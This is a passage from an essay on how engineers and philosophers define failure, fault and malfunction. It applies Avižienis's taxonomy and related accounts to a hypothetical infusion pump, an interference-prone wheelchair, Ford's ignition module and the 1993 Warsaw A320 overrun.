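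Even a standard that predates the accident can be so vague that it is as permissive as hindsight. Before the pump arrived, everyone would have agreed that it must not hurt anybody, and by that standard every injury is a failure. A judge should therefore be able to name a harm that would not count as a failure, such as the sickness that the doctors had accepted. A judge who can't is using "failure" to mean harm. The hindsight objection succeeds against that judge, and it applies to the taxonomy to the extent that the taxonomy doesn't rule such judges out.

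### Harm to people who are not users

Customers may be satisfied with a product that injures other people. Del Frate discusses the large sport utility vehicles (SUVs) that became popular in the United States in the 1990s. Ford earned nearly $8,000 on an SUV such as the Explorer, compared with less than $1,000 on an average sedan. But the weight and stiff frames of these SUVs made severe injuries and deaths substantially more likely in collisions with other vehicles. As late as 1997, a Ford engineering director conceded that crash compatibility, meaning how safely different vehicles collide with each other, was not an active part of design.

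The Explorer did not fail by Chillarege's definition if its buyers were satisfied. If it also met its specification on ordinary roads, it did not fail by Yellman's rule or Nieuwhof's idea of equipment failure either. Del Frate reaches the same conclusion because he measures failure against the design team's goals, though he allows that there may be compelling reasons to call such cars dangerous.

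He explains that engineers develop products for a limited group of people, and that society's priorities influence them mainly through the law. If a law had limited the damage a car may do to other cars, complying with it would have become one of Ford's goals, and an Explorer that exceeded the limit would have failed. This fairly describes how companies work, but it also means that the same collision, with the same injuries, could be a failure in one country but not in another.

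Randell's account allows a wider range of judges, because a judge doesn't have to be a user. The driver of the other car, a coroner or a regulator can each judge the Explorer from their own viewpoint. Dobson and colleagues also recognise that a system can affect people who never use its service interface. But the Explorer's owner can judge it too, and Randell's account doesn't give the injured driver's judgment more weight than the owner's.

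It may help to consider the road network as a larger system. The driver of the small car doesn't use the Explorer, but both drivers use the network, and part of its function is to get them home alive. When a collision kills one of them, we can say that the network has failed, and the Explorer's design may be one of the faults even if the car did everything its makers intended. Somebody then has to judge the network as a whole, and a road safety regulator is better placed to do so than a carmaker that learns about failures from its customers, because the people in the other cars would not be among those customers.

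## How does the framework classify accidents in which the system did what was specified?

In the invented pump example, we know what the doctors wanted and how the wrong number got into the specification. After a real accident, people argue about which document counted as the specification, whether the product met it and what the product was for. An electric wheelchair, a Ford ignition module and an Airbus that overran a runway all raise these questions, because each met at least one requirement its makers had worked to.

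### A procedure

The 2004 taxonomy defines its terms but doesn't give investigators a method for applying them. The steps below are our own arrangement of its definitions, combined with Randell's idea of a judge.

1. Draw the boundary of the system and find the written specification that applied to it at the time of the accident.
2. Compare the system's behaviour with that text. If the text is silent or ambiguous about the event, record that instead of guessing.
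3. State the system's function, who is judging, and what evidence from before the accident supports the judge's view of the function.
4. If the judge finds a failure, trace it to a cause and place the cause among the taxonomy's classes of fault.

Compliance and failure need separate answers, since a manufacturer who is asked whether a product failed will often reply that it complied.

For the last step, Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two options. The right-hand column shows how the pump's mistyped limit of 300 is classified from each viewpoint.

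| Viewpoint | Options | The mistyped limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Arose during development, or during use | Development |
| Boundary | Inside the system, or outside it | Inside |
| Cause | Natural, or human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware, or software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious, or not | Not malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate, or not | Not deliberate |
| Capability | Accidental, or due to incompetence | Accidental |
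| Persistence | Permanent, or transient | Permanent |

Eight choices between two options would give 256 classes, but Avižienis and colleagues identified only 31 likely combinations. Many of the others make no sense, such as those that would describe a lightning strike as deliberate.

A specification fault is always a human-made development fault, because people write specifications and the taxonomy's development phase runs from the user's first idea until the system passes its acceptance tests. This includes faults introduced by rewriting the specification years later, since the taxonomy treats modifying a system in use as more development. The fault's dimension, hardware or software, depends on what the specification describes. For example, a wrong figure for shielding leads to a hardware fault, and a wrong figure for a dose limit leads to a software fault. Classifying the fault by capability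 usually requires an outside opinion, and Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether a harmful mistake came from professional incompetence.

The framework classifies a deliberate fault without malice as a bad decision, in which someone chose the action but did not intend the harm. Such decisions generally come from trade-offs to keep performance acceptable, make a system easier to use or save money. Suppose the pump's designers leave out an air detector because it would double the price and bubbles seem rare, and nobody calls this a fault until a bubble reaches a patient's vein. Avižienis and colleagues write that people often recognise deliberate faults only after a failure, because the developers did not realise at the time that their decision was a fault. The classification is therefore vulnerable to hindsight, since a reasonable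 gamble can look much like a bad decision once a patient has been harmed.

### The wheelchair

A few years before 2004, an electric wheelchair in the Netherlands drove off a subway platform without any command from its user and badly injured her. *The Jammed Wheelchair* (Groot Boerle and Leferink, 2004) reports that her insurance company brought in a laboratory that studied how electrical devices interfere with one another. The laboratory found that a field of only a few volts per metre at 1.89 gigahertz could set the chair moving. Digital telephone networks commonly used that frequency, and the paper identifies a mobile phone booster as the cause.

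The chair met the product standard for electric wheelchairs, as the manufacturer argued, but the standard's test for radio interference stopped at 1 GHz. The judge decided that the manufacturer could have known about telephone networks at 1.89 GHz, and ruled against the company for putting an unsafe product on the market.

In Del Frate's slightly different summary, the court held that the specifications for a wheelchair meant for public spaces should have allowed for interference from telephone networks. That is close to finding a fault in the specification, while the other summary is about what the manufacturer could have foreseen. Both summaries of the judgment are second-hand, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how the court reasoned.

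Under the definition by specification, whether the chair failed depends on which document the investigators treat as the specification. The chair met the standard's clause on interference, but a product standard covers only part of what any one product should do. The manufacturer's own specification presumably also required the chair to move when its user pushed the joystick and to stay still otherwise. A chair that leaves a platform by itself probably doesn't meet that specification, unless it applied only to fields below 1 GHz.

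Under the definition by function, the wheelchair clearly failed, because everyone would have agreed before the accident that a wheelchair should go only where its user steers it.

The chain from fault to failure is also fairly easy to fill in. The telephone signal was an external, human-made, transient fault that arose during use. Such a signal can do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, the taxonomy's term for an internal fault that lets an external fault affect the system. Avižienis and colleagues compare physical interference that "exploits" a lack of shielding to an intruder attacking a computer. The chair's vulnerability was its weak protection, a permanent hardware fault from its development. The error was a false signal to the motors, and the failure was the chair's movement.

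The chain doesn't explain why the protection was weak. That weakness came from a fault in the standard, an omission. According to Groot Boerle and Leferink, the committees behind the wheelchair standards took over the interference requirements almost unchanged from a general standard for industrial sites. The strictest wheelchair requirement was for fields of 12 volts per metre. In practice, manufacturers tested cars at 200 for most frequencies, although cars and wheelchairs use the same streets. In 2004 the wheelchair requirements still covered frequencies only up to 1 GHz. One standard had an optional annex that recommended advising users not to use a mobile phone in the chair, which would not protect them from a nearby booster.

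Groot Boerle and Leferink recommend starting with the places where people will use the chair. Engineers then list the events they most want to avoid, such as the motors starting while the chair is parked, and work backwards to the disturbances that could cause them. Groot Boerle and Leferink think this would very likely have prevented the accident. In effect, the engineers would be writing down part of the function before consulting the standard.

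### Ford's ignition module

In the early 1980s Ford introduced the thick film ignition module, an electronic part of the system that fires the spark plugs. Del Frate describes two of its requirements. The module had to withstand continuous exposure to 125°C, which Ford assumed was the highest temperature in its part of the engine compartment. Garages were also to return no more than 1.6 of every 100 installed modules under warranty, because Ford wanted to beat its Japanese competitors on reliability. The compartment got hotter than 125°C, the modules behaved erratically, and returns rose far above the target.

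Suppose one of these modules reaches 140°C and cuts out, and the engine stalls. The module has not breached the temperature requirement, which covers nothing above 125°C, so under that requirement it either has not failed or cannot be judged. But it has plainly failed at its function, which is to keep the engine running in an ordinary car on an ordinary hot day.

The two definitions agree about the module as a type, because the return rate was also a requirement and the module missed it. The design therefore failed against its specification, although many of the returned modules may not have. The 125°C figure was an assumption about the engine compartment, and testing modules at 125°C could not show that it was wrong. The return rate exposed the mistake because it measured what happened in customers' cars.

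Del Frate also mentions manufacturing defects, assembly problems and poor maintenance as reasons for returns. A module that cut out at 100°C because of a bad joint violated its specification, so it does not belong in this group.

The fault behind the overheating was human-made, permanent and introduced during development. Investigators could say either that 125°C was too low or that the module was in the wrong place, since a higher figure or a cooler position would have corrected the fault. The taxonomy allows either description because it defines a fault as a judged cause.

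Whether the fault was deliberate is harder to determine. If the engineers misjudged the temperature, the fault was a mistake. If somebody knew the real temperature and kept the position because moving the module would cost money, it was deliberate. In a long California lawsuit, Judge Michael Ballachey ruled that Ford had sought to mislead authorities and consumers, and said the case was about "concealment of a dangerous condition", according to The Auto Channel's *Judge Affirms Calif. Ford TFI Recall* (2000). Ford denied all wrongdoing. Even a finding of concealment doesn't show that the fault was deliberate, because people can conceal a fault they made by accident.

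The judges in this case, in Randell's sense, also disagreed. Ballachey ordered a recall of vehicles sold between 1983 and 1995. Trailer Life's *Judge Orders Ford Recall* puts the number at 1.7 million or more and reports that the plaintiffs never demonstrated any deaths or injuries from stalling. Ford replied, in just-auto's *Ford Motor Company statement on Howard vs Ford ruling*, that the federal road safety regulator had investigated these vehicles several times and found no evidence of a safety defect trend. The regulator and an annoyed driver can both be right, because the regulator was looking for danger, and an engine that stalls at a traffic light has failed even if nobody gets hurt.

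### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw published the official account, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, in 1994.

An A320 slows down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. The reversers direct engine thrust forwards. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. Using the spoilers or reversers in flight could make the aircraft crash, so the A320's computers allowed them only when the aircraft met a test for being on the ground.

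| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing gear legs compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | Both main landing gear legs compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both main legs above 80% of a reference speed that the computer calculates |

The landing took nine seconds to meet these conditions. Earlier crews had warned of windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed. The wind had also shifted behind them, and the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They banked right to counter the crosswind, and the right leg touched first.

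Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated that when the nose wheel touched, at an airspeed of 149 knots, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's 59, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main legs takes at least 12.6 tonnes. He estimates that braking would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level. Wheel speed, the other condition for deploying the spoilers, did not help because the tyres were sliding on a film of water (aquaplaning) and did not spin up properly.

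| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | The right main wheels touch at a ground speed of 170 knots |
| 3 | 1,028 m | The nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | The pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | The left main wheels touch, and the computers release the spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully up |
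| About 13 | About 1,830 m | The wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
| 34 | 2,890 m | It hits the embankment |

The commission named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions as the cause. The pilots could have broken off the landing and gone around, and the commission thought they should have. It added that design features limiting the use of the brakes had affected the crew's actions, as had a manual that gave too little information about how far extra speed lengthens a landing. Although the commission found the aircraft serviceable, it recommended that Airbus study ways to let pilots override the lock on the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, which the design did not allow.

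Deciding whether the braking system failed under the definition by specification should start from the specification its engineers worked to. The public descriptions cover the finished system instead, and they are not perfectly clear. The commission states in one passage that the wheel brakes depended on the 72-knot condition and in another that they did not. Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the flight crew manual's description of the brakes into formal diagrams, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps in the description. Still, nothing in the commission's findings suggests that the braking system departed from its design. If the specification contained the same conditions as the design, the system did not fail under this definition.

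Under the definition by function, whether the system failed depends on how we state the function. We could state it as "slow the aircraft once it is on the ground, and never in the air". By that standard the system failed at some point in the nine seconds, though it is hard to say when. At first contact the aircraft was barely "on the ground", since only one leg was touching the runway and the wings still carried most of the weight. Four seconds later the nose wheel was down and the pilots had asked for reverse thrust, and by then it would be strange to call the aircraft airborne.

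Another candidate is "slow the aircraft in any landing within its operating limits". The tailwind put this landing outside those limits, so it resembles Nieuwhof's one-ton truck with 25 tons on board. Leyman's figures show that whether the software was adequate could depend on which manual the crew followed. He calculates that the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots when they expected windshear, which left a margin of three knots. Airbus's own manual allowed 15, which left eight. Leyman thought three knots insufficient in gusty weather and eight "much more reasonable".

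We would leave the functional verdict on Warsaw undetermined. Most pilots would probably say that brakes should work when the aircraft is rolling along a runway, but Airbus could fairly answer that it had never promised this for a landing so far outside the limits. The Independent reported early in the investigation that Airbus denied that a design fault had caused the crash.

Whether the logic contributed to the crash is a separate question from whether it failed. To assess its contribution, Leyman estimated where the aircraft would have stopped if one factor had been different and the rest had stayed the same.

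| Change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Braking starts once one main leg and the nose wheel are down, as on the A330 and A340 | 2,745 m |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 m |
| Tailwind within the limit of 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| Airspeed no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |

Either different braking logic or a slower approach would have stopped the aircraft with about 50 metres to spare. Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 metres for the different logic, but in his calculations that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. Leyman concludes that looking for a single cause is not worthwhile. According to the University of Bielefeld, he was formerly responsible for the A320's landing gear engineering at British Aerospace, so he knew the design well and may have been inclined to defend it. But he did criticise the logic, and he published his figures so that others could judge for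 themselves.

The taxonomy fits this case reasonably well, since Avižienis and colleagues expect investigators to find several coexisting faults behind a system failure. The pilots' decisions were human-made faults from outside the aircraft, and the water on the runway was a natural fault. If the ground test was also a fault, it was probably a deliberate one, because its designers accepted some delay on the ground in exchange for protection in the air. People began to call that a bad decision only after the crash.

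### Errors that look normal from inside

In the pump with the 8-bit register, anyone who knows the design can find the error by looking at the register, which holds 0 when the pump has delivered 256 units. At Warsaw, inspecting the internal states would not have revealed an error, because each was the one that the designers had provided for. The landing gear legs carried too little weight to compress, the switches correctly indicated this, and the software correctly computed that its test for being on the ground had not been met. The result "not on the ground" is an error only when compared with the aircraft's actual position on the runway.

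The definitions allow this, because errors, like failures, are relative to the function. But they leave it unclear where the error is and when it begins. In the pump with the mistyped limit, the most obvious candidate is the 300 stored in the software. Every such pump then has an error from the moment a nurse switches it on, even if its patient never wants more than 50 units, and the fault is never dormant. Alternatively, the error is the result "below the limit" that the software computes at the 201st request. The taxonomy doesn't choose between these readings, but the second seems better to us because it keeps the useful difference between a dormant fault and an active one.

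The difficulty matters in practice because it affects error detection. A check based on the specification will accept whatever the specification wrongly allows. A second computer on the A320, applying the same test to the same switches, would have produced the same result as the first. In the taxonomy, such an error is latent, meaning that no mechanism has detected it, and any resulting failure is unsignalled.

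The A320 did carry an instrument that measured its height above the ground. During the nine seconds before the left wheels touched, the flight recorder shows a height of zero, apart from a single reading of two feet. It might not have been safe to let the height alone release the reversers, because one second before the wheels touched, the reading was already down to two feet. But a check that compared the height with the position of the landing-gear legs could have raised an alarm within a second or two that the two measurements conflicted.

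A check can reveal a mistake in a specification only if it uses information from outside that specification. At Warsaw, the check could have used another physical measurement, and for the pump it could use a published maximum dose. Ford's warranty returns also provided such a check, but more slowly. A mechanic who removed an erratic module from a hot engine and tested it at 125°C might well have found nothing wrong.

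Wheelchair controllers also have internal safeguards, typically a separate circuit that monitors the main processor and can apply the brakes, as Groot Boerle and Leferink describe. Designers follow the rule that no single failure may cause a hazard. But a radio signal can disturb both circuits at once, and tests that stop at 1 GHz will miss any higher frequency that does so. Groot Boerle and Leferink therefore want designers to build the two circuits with different technologies and different levels of immunity, and to test the whole chair above 1 GHz.

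### Separate programs from one specification

Identical spares share their design mistakes, so Avižienis and colleagues recommend design diversity for tolerating mistakes that recur reliably. Separate teams design and build several versions for the same function, and a voting program compares the results and follows the majority. This works to the extent that the teams make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of another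 program, which they took to be correct.

Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, and as many as eight failed on a few of these. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the frequencies may not carry over to professional teams. The result does show that programmers who work separately can still make related mistakes.

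The experiment could measure only mistakes in following the specification, because its correct answers came from a program that solved the problem as specified. If the specification had been wrong, a program that implemented it correctly would still have passed.

Diversity helps more with some specification faults than with others. Suppose three teams write software for the pump. If the specification sets a limit of "300 units a day" and the teams read "day" differently, their programs' outputs will differ just after midnight, which may lead somebody to the ambiguity. If the specification omits air bubbles, one team may think of them anyway. But if it clearly sets the limit at 300 and the doctors want 200, all three programs will deliver the 201st unit, and voting will not detect the fault.

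Voting can even make matters worse. One team might know the drug, distrust the 300 and quietly build in a limit of 200. At the 201st request, its program would vote to stop, but the other two would outvote it and the patient would get the overdose. Engineers who later read the log would see one program that keeps disagreeing with the other two, and might well change it even though it was the only correct one.

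A hospital could separate the work earlier by having two groups each interview the doctors and write a specification. That would probably catch a typing mistake, since both groups would be unlikely to make the same one. It would not reveal the danger to patients with weak kidneys, because the doctors did not know about it and would have given both groups the same limit. Avižienis and colleagues likewise note that independent faults, especially omissions, can lead to similar errors.

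### The verdicts

The table applies the procedure to the three accidents and to the main variants of the pump. A case is undetermined if competent judges who know all the facts could still reach different functional verdicts.

| Type of case | Example | Against the specification | Against the function | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate specification, faulty product | The 8-bit register | Failure | Failure | Settled |
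| Clear but mistaken requirement | The mistyped limit of 300 | No failure | Failure | Settled |
| Silent specification, agreed function | The air bubble | Depends on the convention for silence | Failure | Settled |
| Standard that covers only part of the function | The wheelchair | No failure against the standard, probably a failure against the maker's own specification | Failure | Settled |
| Wrong assumption about the surroundings, one item | A Ford module above 125°C | No failure, or no verdict | Failure | Settled |
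| Wrong assumption about the surroundings, whole type | Ford's modules and the return target | Failure | Failure | Settled |
| Ambiguous specification, one meaning intended | "300 units a day", when the doctors meant any 24 hours | Depends on the reading | Failure if the pump exceeds the intended limit | Settled |
| Ambiguous specification, nobody had considered the case | The same words, when nobody had thought about midnight | Depends on the reading | Depends on what users were entitled to expect | **Undetermined** |
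| Trade-off that goes wrong outside the operating limits | Warsaw | No failure, if the specification matched the design | Depends on whether the function extends beyond the limits | **Undetermined** |
| Danger that nobody knew about | Weak kidneys and the limit of 200 | No failure | Depends on how broadly the judge states the function | **Undetermined** |
| Harm that the designers foresaw and accepted | Sickness in one patient in ten | No failure | No failure | Settled, though the patient is still sick |

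## Can something that follows its design malfunction?

People usually say that a pump with a burnt-out motor has malfunctioned, but they may call a pump whose designers chose the wrong limit only badly designed. If this distinction is real and not just a habit of speech, the pump with the mistyped limit of 300 can injure patients without ever malfunctioning. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether a device that follows its design can malfunction, and so do researchers in applied ontology, who write definitions precise enough for computers to reason with.

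### Three independent kinds of failure

The engineers who disagreed about the corroded chemical trailer, which still held its load, were using different notions of failure. Del Frate distinguishes three:

- A function-based failure is the IEC's 1990 notion, the end of an item's ability to perform a required function.
- A specification-based failure is the end of its ability to perform as specified, provided people have used it under the conditions its designers stated.
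- A material-based failure is a permanent change in the item's material or shape that stops it performing as specified, or makes this substantially more likely.

The trailer had only a material-based failure. Somebody had probably washed its steel barrel with water containing corrosive bacteria and not dried it. The designers had not meant the steel to withstand that, so the damage did not count as a specification-based failure. Del Frate varies the story to show that each kind of failure can occur without the others.

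| What happens to the barrel | Function-based | Specification-based | Material-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria corrode it, but it still holds liquid | No | No | Yes |
| Bacteria corrode a hole in it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defective steel corrodes, but the barrel still holds liquid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Defective steel corrodes until it leaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bad weld leaks | Yes | Yes | No |
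| A bad weld leaves a gap at the top, above the usual level of the liquid | No | Yes | No |
| Someone overfills it, and liquid leaks through the flanges | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing goes wrong | No | No | No |

The distinction between material failure and functional failure explains an apparent contradiction in a report on faulty car seat belts. Small pieces had broken off the release button and jammed the latch. The investigators wrote that the breakage did not affect the button's own function, but a few sentences later they described the button's "failure". The button's material had failed, and this made the latch fail in its function. Some parts can also fail by staying intact, as when a shear pin designed to break under overload does not break.

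The mistyped pump is harder to assign to a row. Nothing in it has worn or cracked, and it performs as specified, which rules out two of the three kinds of failure. Whether it has the third kind, a function-based failure, depends on who sets the acceptable limits. Del Frate writes that it is enough for the manufacturer to specify them, and this manufacturer specified 300, which would put the pump in the last row, with the barrel that has nothing wrong with it. If the doctors set the limit, the pump belongs with the overfilled barrel, although nobody has misused it. Neither row describes a product whose specification is wrong.

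### Missing the design team's goals

Del Frate's broader notion, "product failure", applies when a product does not meet its design team's goals. It therefore covers the mistyped pump, as well as the wheelchair and the ignition module, whose written requirements expressed those goals badly.

Products can also fail in this sense while they still perform their required functions. Del Frate describes a swing bridge that moved as required but did not meet its goal for durability. It ran on three castors and had worked as expected for six months when the first routine inspection found that the castors were wearing out, and engineers took them out of service.

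He also distinguishes product failure from a design flaw. Apple announced black and white versions of the iPhone 4 in June 2010, but the white model did not reach shops until the following April. Technology experts blamed a supplier that could not make enough white glass panels to the required thickness and opacity. A new supplier then made them to the same specification, so Apple had missed a goal but did not have to change the design. Conversely, a new environmental law may force a company to redesign a product that has not failed.

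Sport utility vehicles are a harder case for Del Frate's definition, since he does not count their danger to people in other cars as a product failure. The definition covers mistakes in turning goals into documents, but not harmful gaps in the goals themselves.

However, he identifies the goals differently in the two cases. He infers the wheelchair's goals from the kind of product it is, writing that the main goal is something people can safely use on public roads. He bases Ford's goals on what an engineering director said about the design work. If he had inferred those from the kind of product too, safety on public roads would have been an obvious candidate, and the Ford Explorer might have failed.

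His best defence is that the wheelchair injured its own user. He holds that every design team aims to satisfy its users' needs, so that goal counts even if the team never wrote it down. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means the definition covers users automatically and other people only if the team or the law has considered them.

A design may put even users' interests second. In the 1920s, General Electric had to choose between water and air cooling for its household refrigerators. It chose air cooling, which would cost owners about $1.30 more in electricity every six months, because its most important customers were the electricity companies. The extra cost would not be a product failure, since it served the company's goals.

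### Why a copy of a program cannot malfunction

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two ways an artefact can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is an example. It misfunctions if it performs its function but also has an unwanted side effect, as when a film camera takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

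Floridi and colleagues treat not burning anyone as a constraint on how a camera performs its function of taking pictures. One could instead make it part of the function, so that a hot camera simply dysfunctions. They reply that such a description would never end, because a camera also shouldn't produce smoke, foul smells or distracting noises. Treating these as constraints lets judges criticise a harmful product without stretching its function to exclude every possible harm.

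A harmful side effect counts as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. A gas oven with an inadequate heat shield misfunctions when it scorches the kitchen floor, because other ovens cook without doing so. Petrol cars pollute, but Floridi and colleagues did not call this a misfunction while drivers lacked a comparable alternative. They expected that judgement to change as cleaner cars became widely available at similar cost, so a car could begin to misfunction without anyone altering it.

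Floridi and colleagues base their argument about software on the difference between a type, such as a model of camera, and a token, which is one particular camera. We judge whether a token dysfunctions by comparing it with others of its type. But all copies of a compiled program contain the same instructions and, on sound hardware, do the same thing. No copy can be less reliable than the rest, so no copy can dysfunction. If a scratched disc corrupts an instruction, they are inclined to blame the disc.

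A single copy of a program can't misfunction either, because every copy has the same side effect. A patch for the game EVE Online included a file with the same name as the operating system's start-up file, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the patch had this defect, so Floridi and colleagues attribute the problem to the patch's design.

They do allow a loose sense in which a whole type of software can misfunction. If one word processor restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and a rival program does not, the first misfunctions compared with the second. Even then, they say, the cause is always a mistake in the design or specification.

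In one of their examples, a program that should multiply two numbers adds them instead because of a programming mistake. They judge each copy by the addition it performs and conclude that it does not malfunction. This is more lenient than defining failure by the specification. If the specification requires multiplication, the program fails when it is given 2 and 3 and returns 5.

By the same reasoning, no copy of the pump's software malfunctions when it allows the 201st unit. The specification fault is a mistake by the people who wrote the document. Avižienis and colleagues would attribute it to them too, but under their 2004 taxonomy the overdose is also a failure of the pump. Floridi and colleagues could say only that this model of pump misfunctions, since other pumps relieve pain without giving the extra dose.

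The conclusion can apply to hardware too. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, Floridi and colleagues would say that the model was badly designed. They would say that each camera dysfunctioned only if they were comparing it with cameras in general. Safety standards similarly distinguish systematic failures from random ones. Hardware can have both kinds, while software has only systematic failures.

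### Replies

The argument builds on *Miscomputation* (2013), in which two of its proponents, Fresco and Primiero, classified the ways computing systems go wrong and concluded that malfunction in the philosophers' usual sense is only one of them. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst replied that design errors should not count as miscomputations. He argued that a programmer's error cannot make a computing mechanism miscompute if the mechanism is working correctly as a physical device.

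That seems right about the processor in the mistyped pump, which correctly determines that 200 is below the limit of 300. But the pump may still be failing, because a system can fail while one of its components delivers correct service.

In *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) also directly challenge the claim that software cannot malfunction. They argue that the claim depends on two false assumptions. The first is that software engineers completely control what a machine does. In fact, software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second is that software is self-contained. Many people and organisations now help create and run a program, so its performance can vary even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

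The point about control matters more for blame than for classification, since a fault that nobody could have found may still be a design fault. The point about self-containment is more damaging. Suppose two hospitals install identical copies of the pump's software, and one hospital's network then sends its pumps the time in a different time zone, so that the two hospitals' pumps reset their daily totals at different hours. We could still call this a design error, but we would have to say whether it was in the pump, the network or the agreement between them. De Haas and Houkes write that questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally have no single, clear answer.

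Their objection does not apply to the mistyped limit. Every copy of the software contains the 300, whatever machine it runs on, and somebody can say exactly where the mistake is.

### Experts' models and dispositions

Compagno and Borgo developed MALFO, a formal ontology of malfunctions. It covers happenings that experts consider unwanted, meaning that what is occurring does not match an expert's "ideal mental model". MALFO classifies these happenings by their causes and effects, and by whether they are compatible with an artefact's normal function.

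A malfunction is anything incompatible with an item's function. A fault is a state that is incompatible with the function and has an internal cause, such as a car headlight that stays dark because its bulb has blown. If the cause is a cut wire elsewhere in the car, the headlight is only in a "down state", and replacing it would not help. A failure is an event that is incompatible with the function and brings about a fault.

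MALFO does not define malfunction by a written specification, so a pump that obeys its specification can still malfunction. A doctor whose ideal model includes a limit of 200 units would find a malfunction at the 201st. It probably wouldn't be a failure, though, because the limit was already wrong before the patient pressed the button. It looks more like what Compagno and Borgo call a non-performance event, as when a driver turns the switch and a headlight with a blown bulb doesn't come on. They leave the question of who is responsible outside the ontology.

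MALFO handles the corroded trailer less well. A harmful condition that does not yet interfere with an artefact's function counts as a "failure condition" only if it contributes to a failure that actually happens. If the owner scraps the barrel before it leaks, the corrosion does not qualify. Compagno and Borgo acknowledge that they cannot faithfully represent damage that only makes failure more likely, although such damage is a large part of what safety inspectors look for.

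Another recent account relies on dispositions, which are properties that show in certain circumstances, as a glass's fragility shows when the glass breaks. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, use the broader term "realizable entity". They hold, roughly, that an artefact is malfunctioning if someone means to use it for the purpose it was made for and it does not realise the relevant function. A clay pot made to hold liquid is malfunctioning if it doesn't hold the liquid someone wants to keep in it.

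They extend this to natural objects that people use, so a pebble used as a paperweight malfunctions if a very strong gust blows the paper away. That seems too harsh, because the conditions were exceptional. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whose definition they discuss, avoids this result for designed artefacts by requiring a competent operator and the conditions the artefact was designed for. Her definition would also excuse the one-ton truck that collapsed under 25 tons.

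Toyoshima and Jansen leave software aside, but their account should apply to the pump as a physical object. They assume that an object's functions depend on dispositions it has. The mistyped pump has never had a disposition to stop at 200, so it probably can't malfunction by continuing to 300. Jansen's earlier definition suits this case better. Under that definition, an object has a malfunction if it has a function but lacks the matching disposition. The pump would then have had a malfunction since it left the factory, if stopping at 200 is its function.

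### The doses around midnight

The accounts also differ about the pump with the ambiguous limit of "300 units a day". In this case, its engineers have counted by calendar day, and a patient receives 300 units just before midnight and another 300 just after. The table applies each account to this case.

| Account | The doctors meant any 24 hours | Nobody had thought about midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Del Frate, function-based | Depends on whether the doctors or the manufacturer set the limit | No failure by the manufacturer's limit |
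| Del Frate, specification-based | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading |
| Del Frate, material-based | No failure | No failure |
| Del Frate, product failure | Failure, if the team's goal was to meet the doctors' limit | Depends on how broadly we describe the team's goal |
| Floridi and colleagues | No copy of the software malfunctions, but the model of pump misfunctions | No copy of the software malfunctions, and the verdict on the model is open |
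| Compagno and Borgo | Malfunction, if the expert shares the doctors' model | Depends on the expert |
| Toyoshima and Jansen | Probably not malfunctioning | Probably not malfunctioning |

Toyoshima and Jansen's account gives the same answer in both columns because the engineers built the pump to count by calendar day, and it does. The pump never had a disposition to enforce a limit over any 24-hour period.

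Floridi and colleagues' approach is hard to apply to the last column because it requires a better pump for comparison. They consider two products that do the same job, each with its own unwanted effect, and propose judging both against a possible design that has neither effect. No such design exists here, because when the patient asks for a 301st unit within 24 hours, a pump must either deliver it or leave the patient in pain. We must decide which of these is worse before we can say which pump misfunctions.

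Compagno and Borgo's account requires a similar decision, because a pain specialist and a software engineer may have different ideal models of the pump. An expert may also form a view of what happened at midnight only after hearing that a patient was harmed, which brings back the problem of hindsight. Compagno and Borgo used a theorem prover to check that their definitions are consistent, but this doesn't establish whether 600 units in twelve hours is unwanted.

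## Should safety be defined by harm rather than failure?

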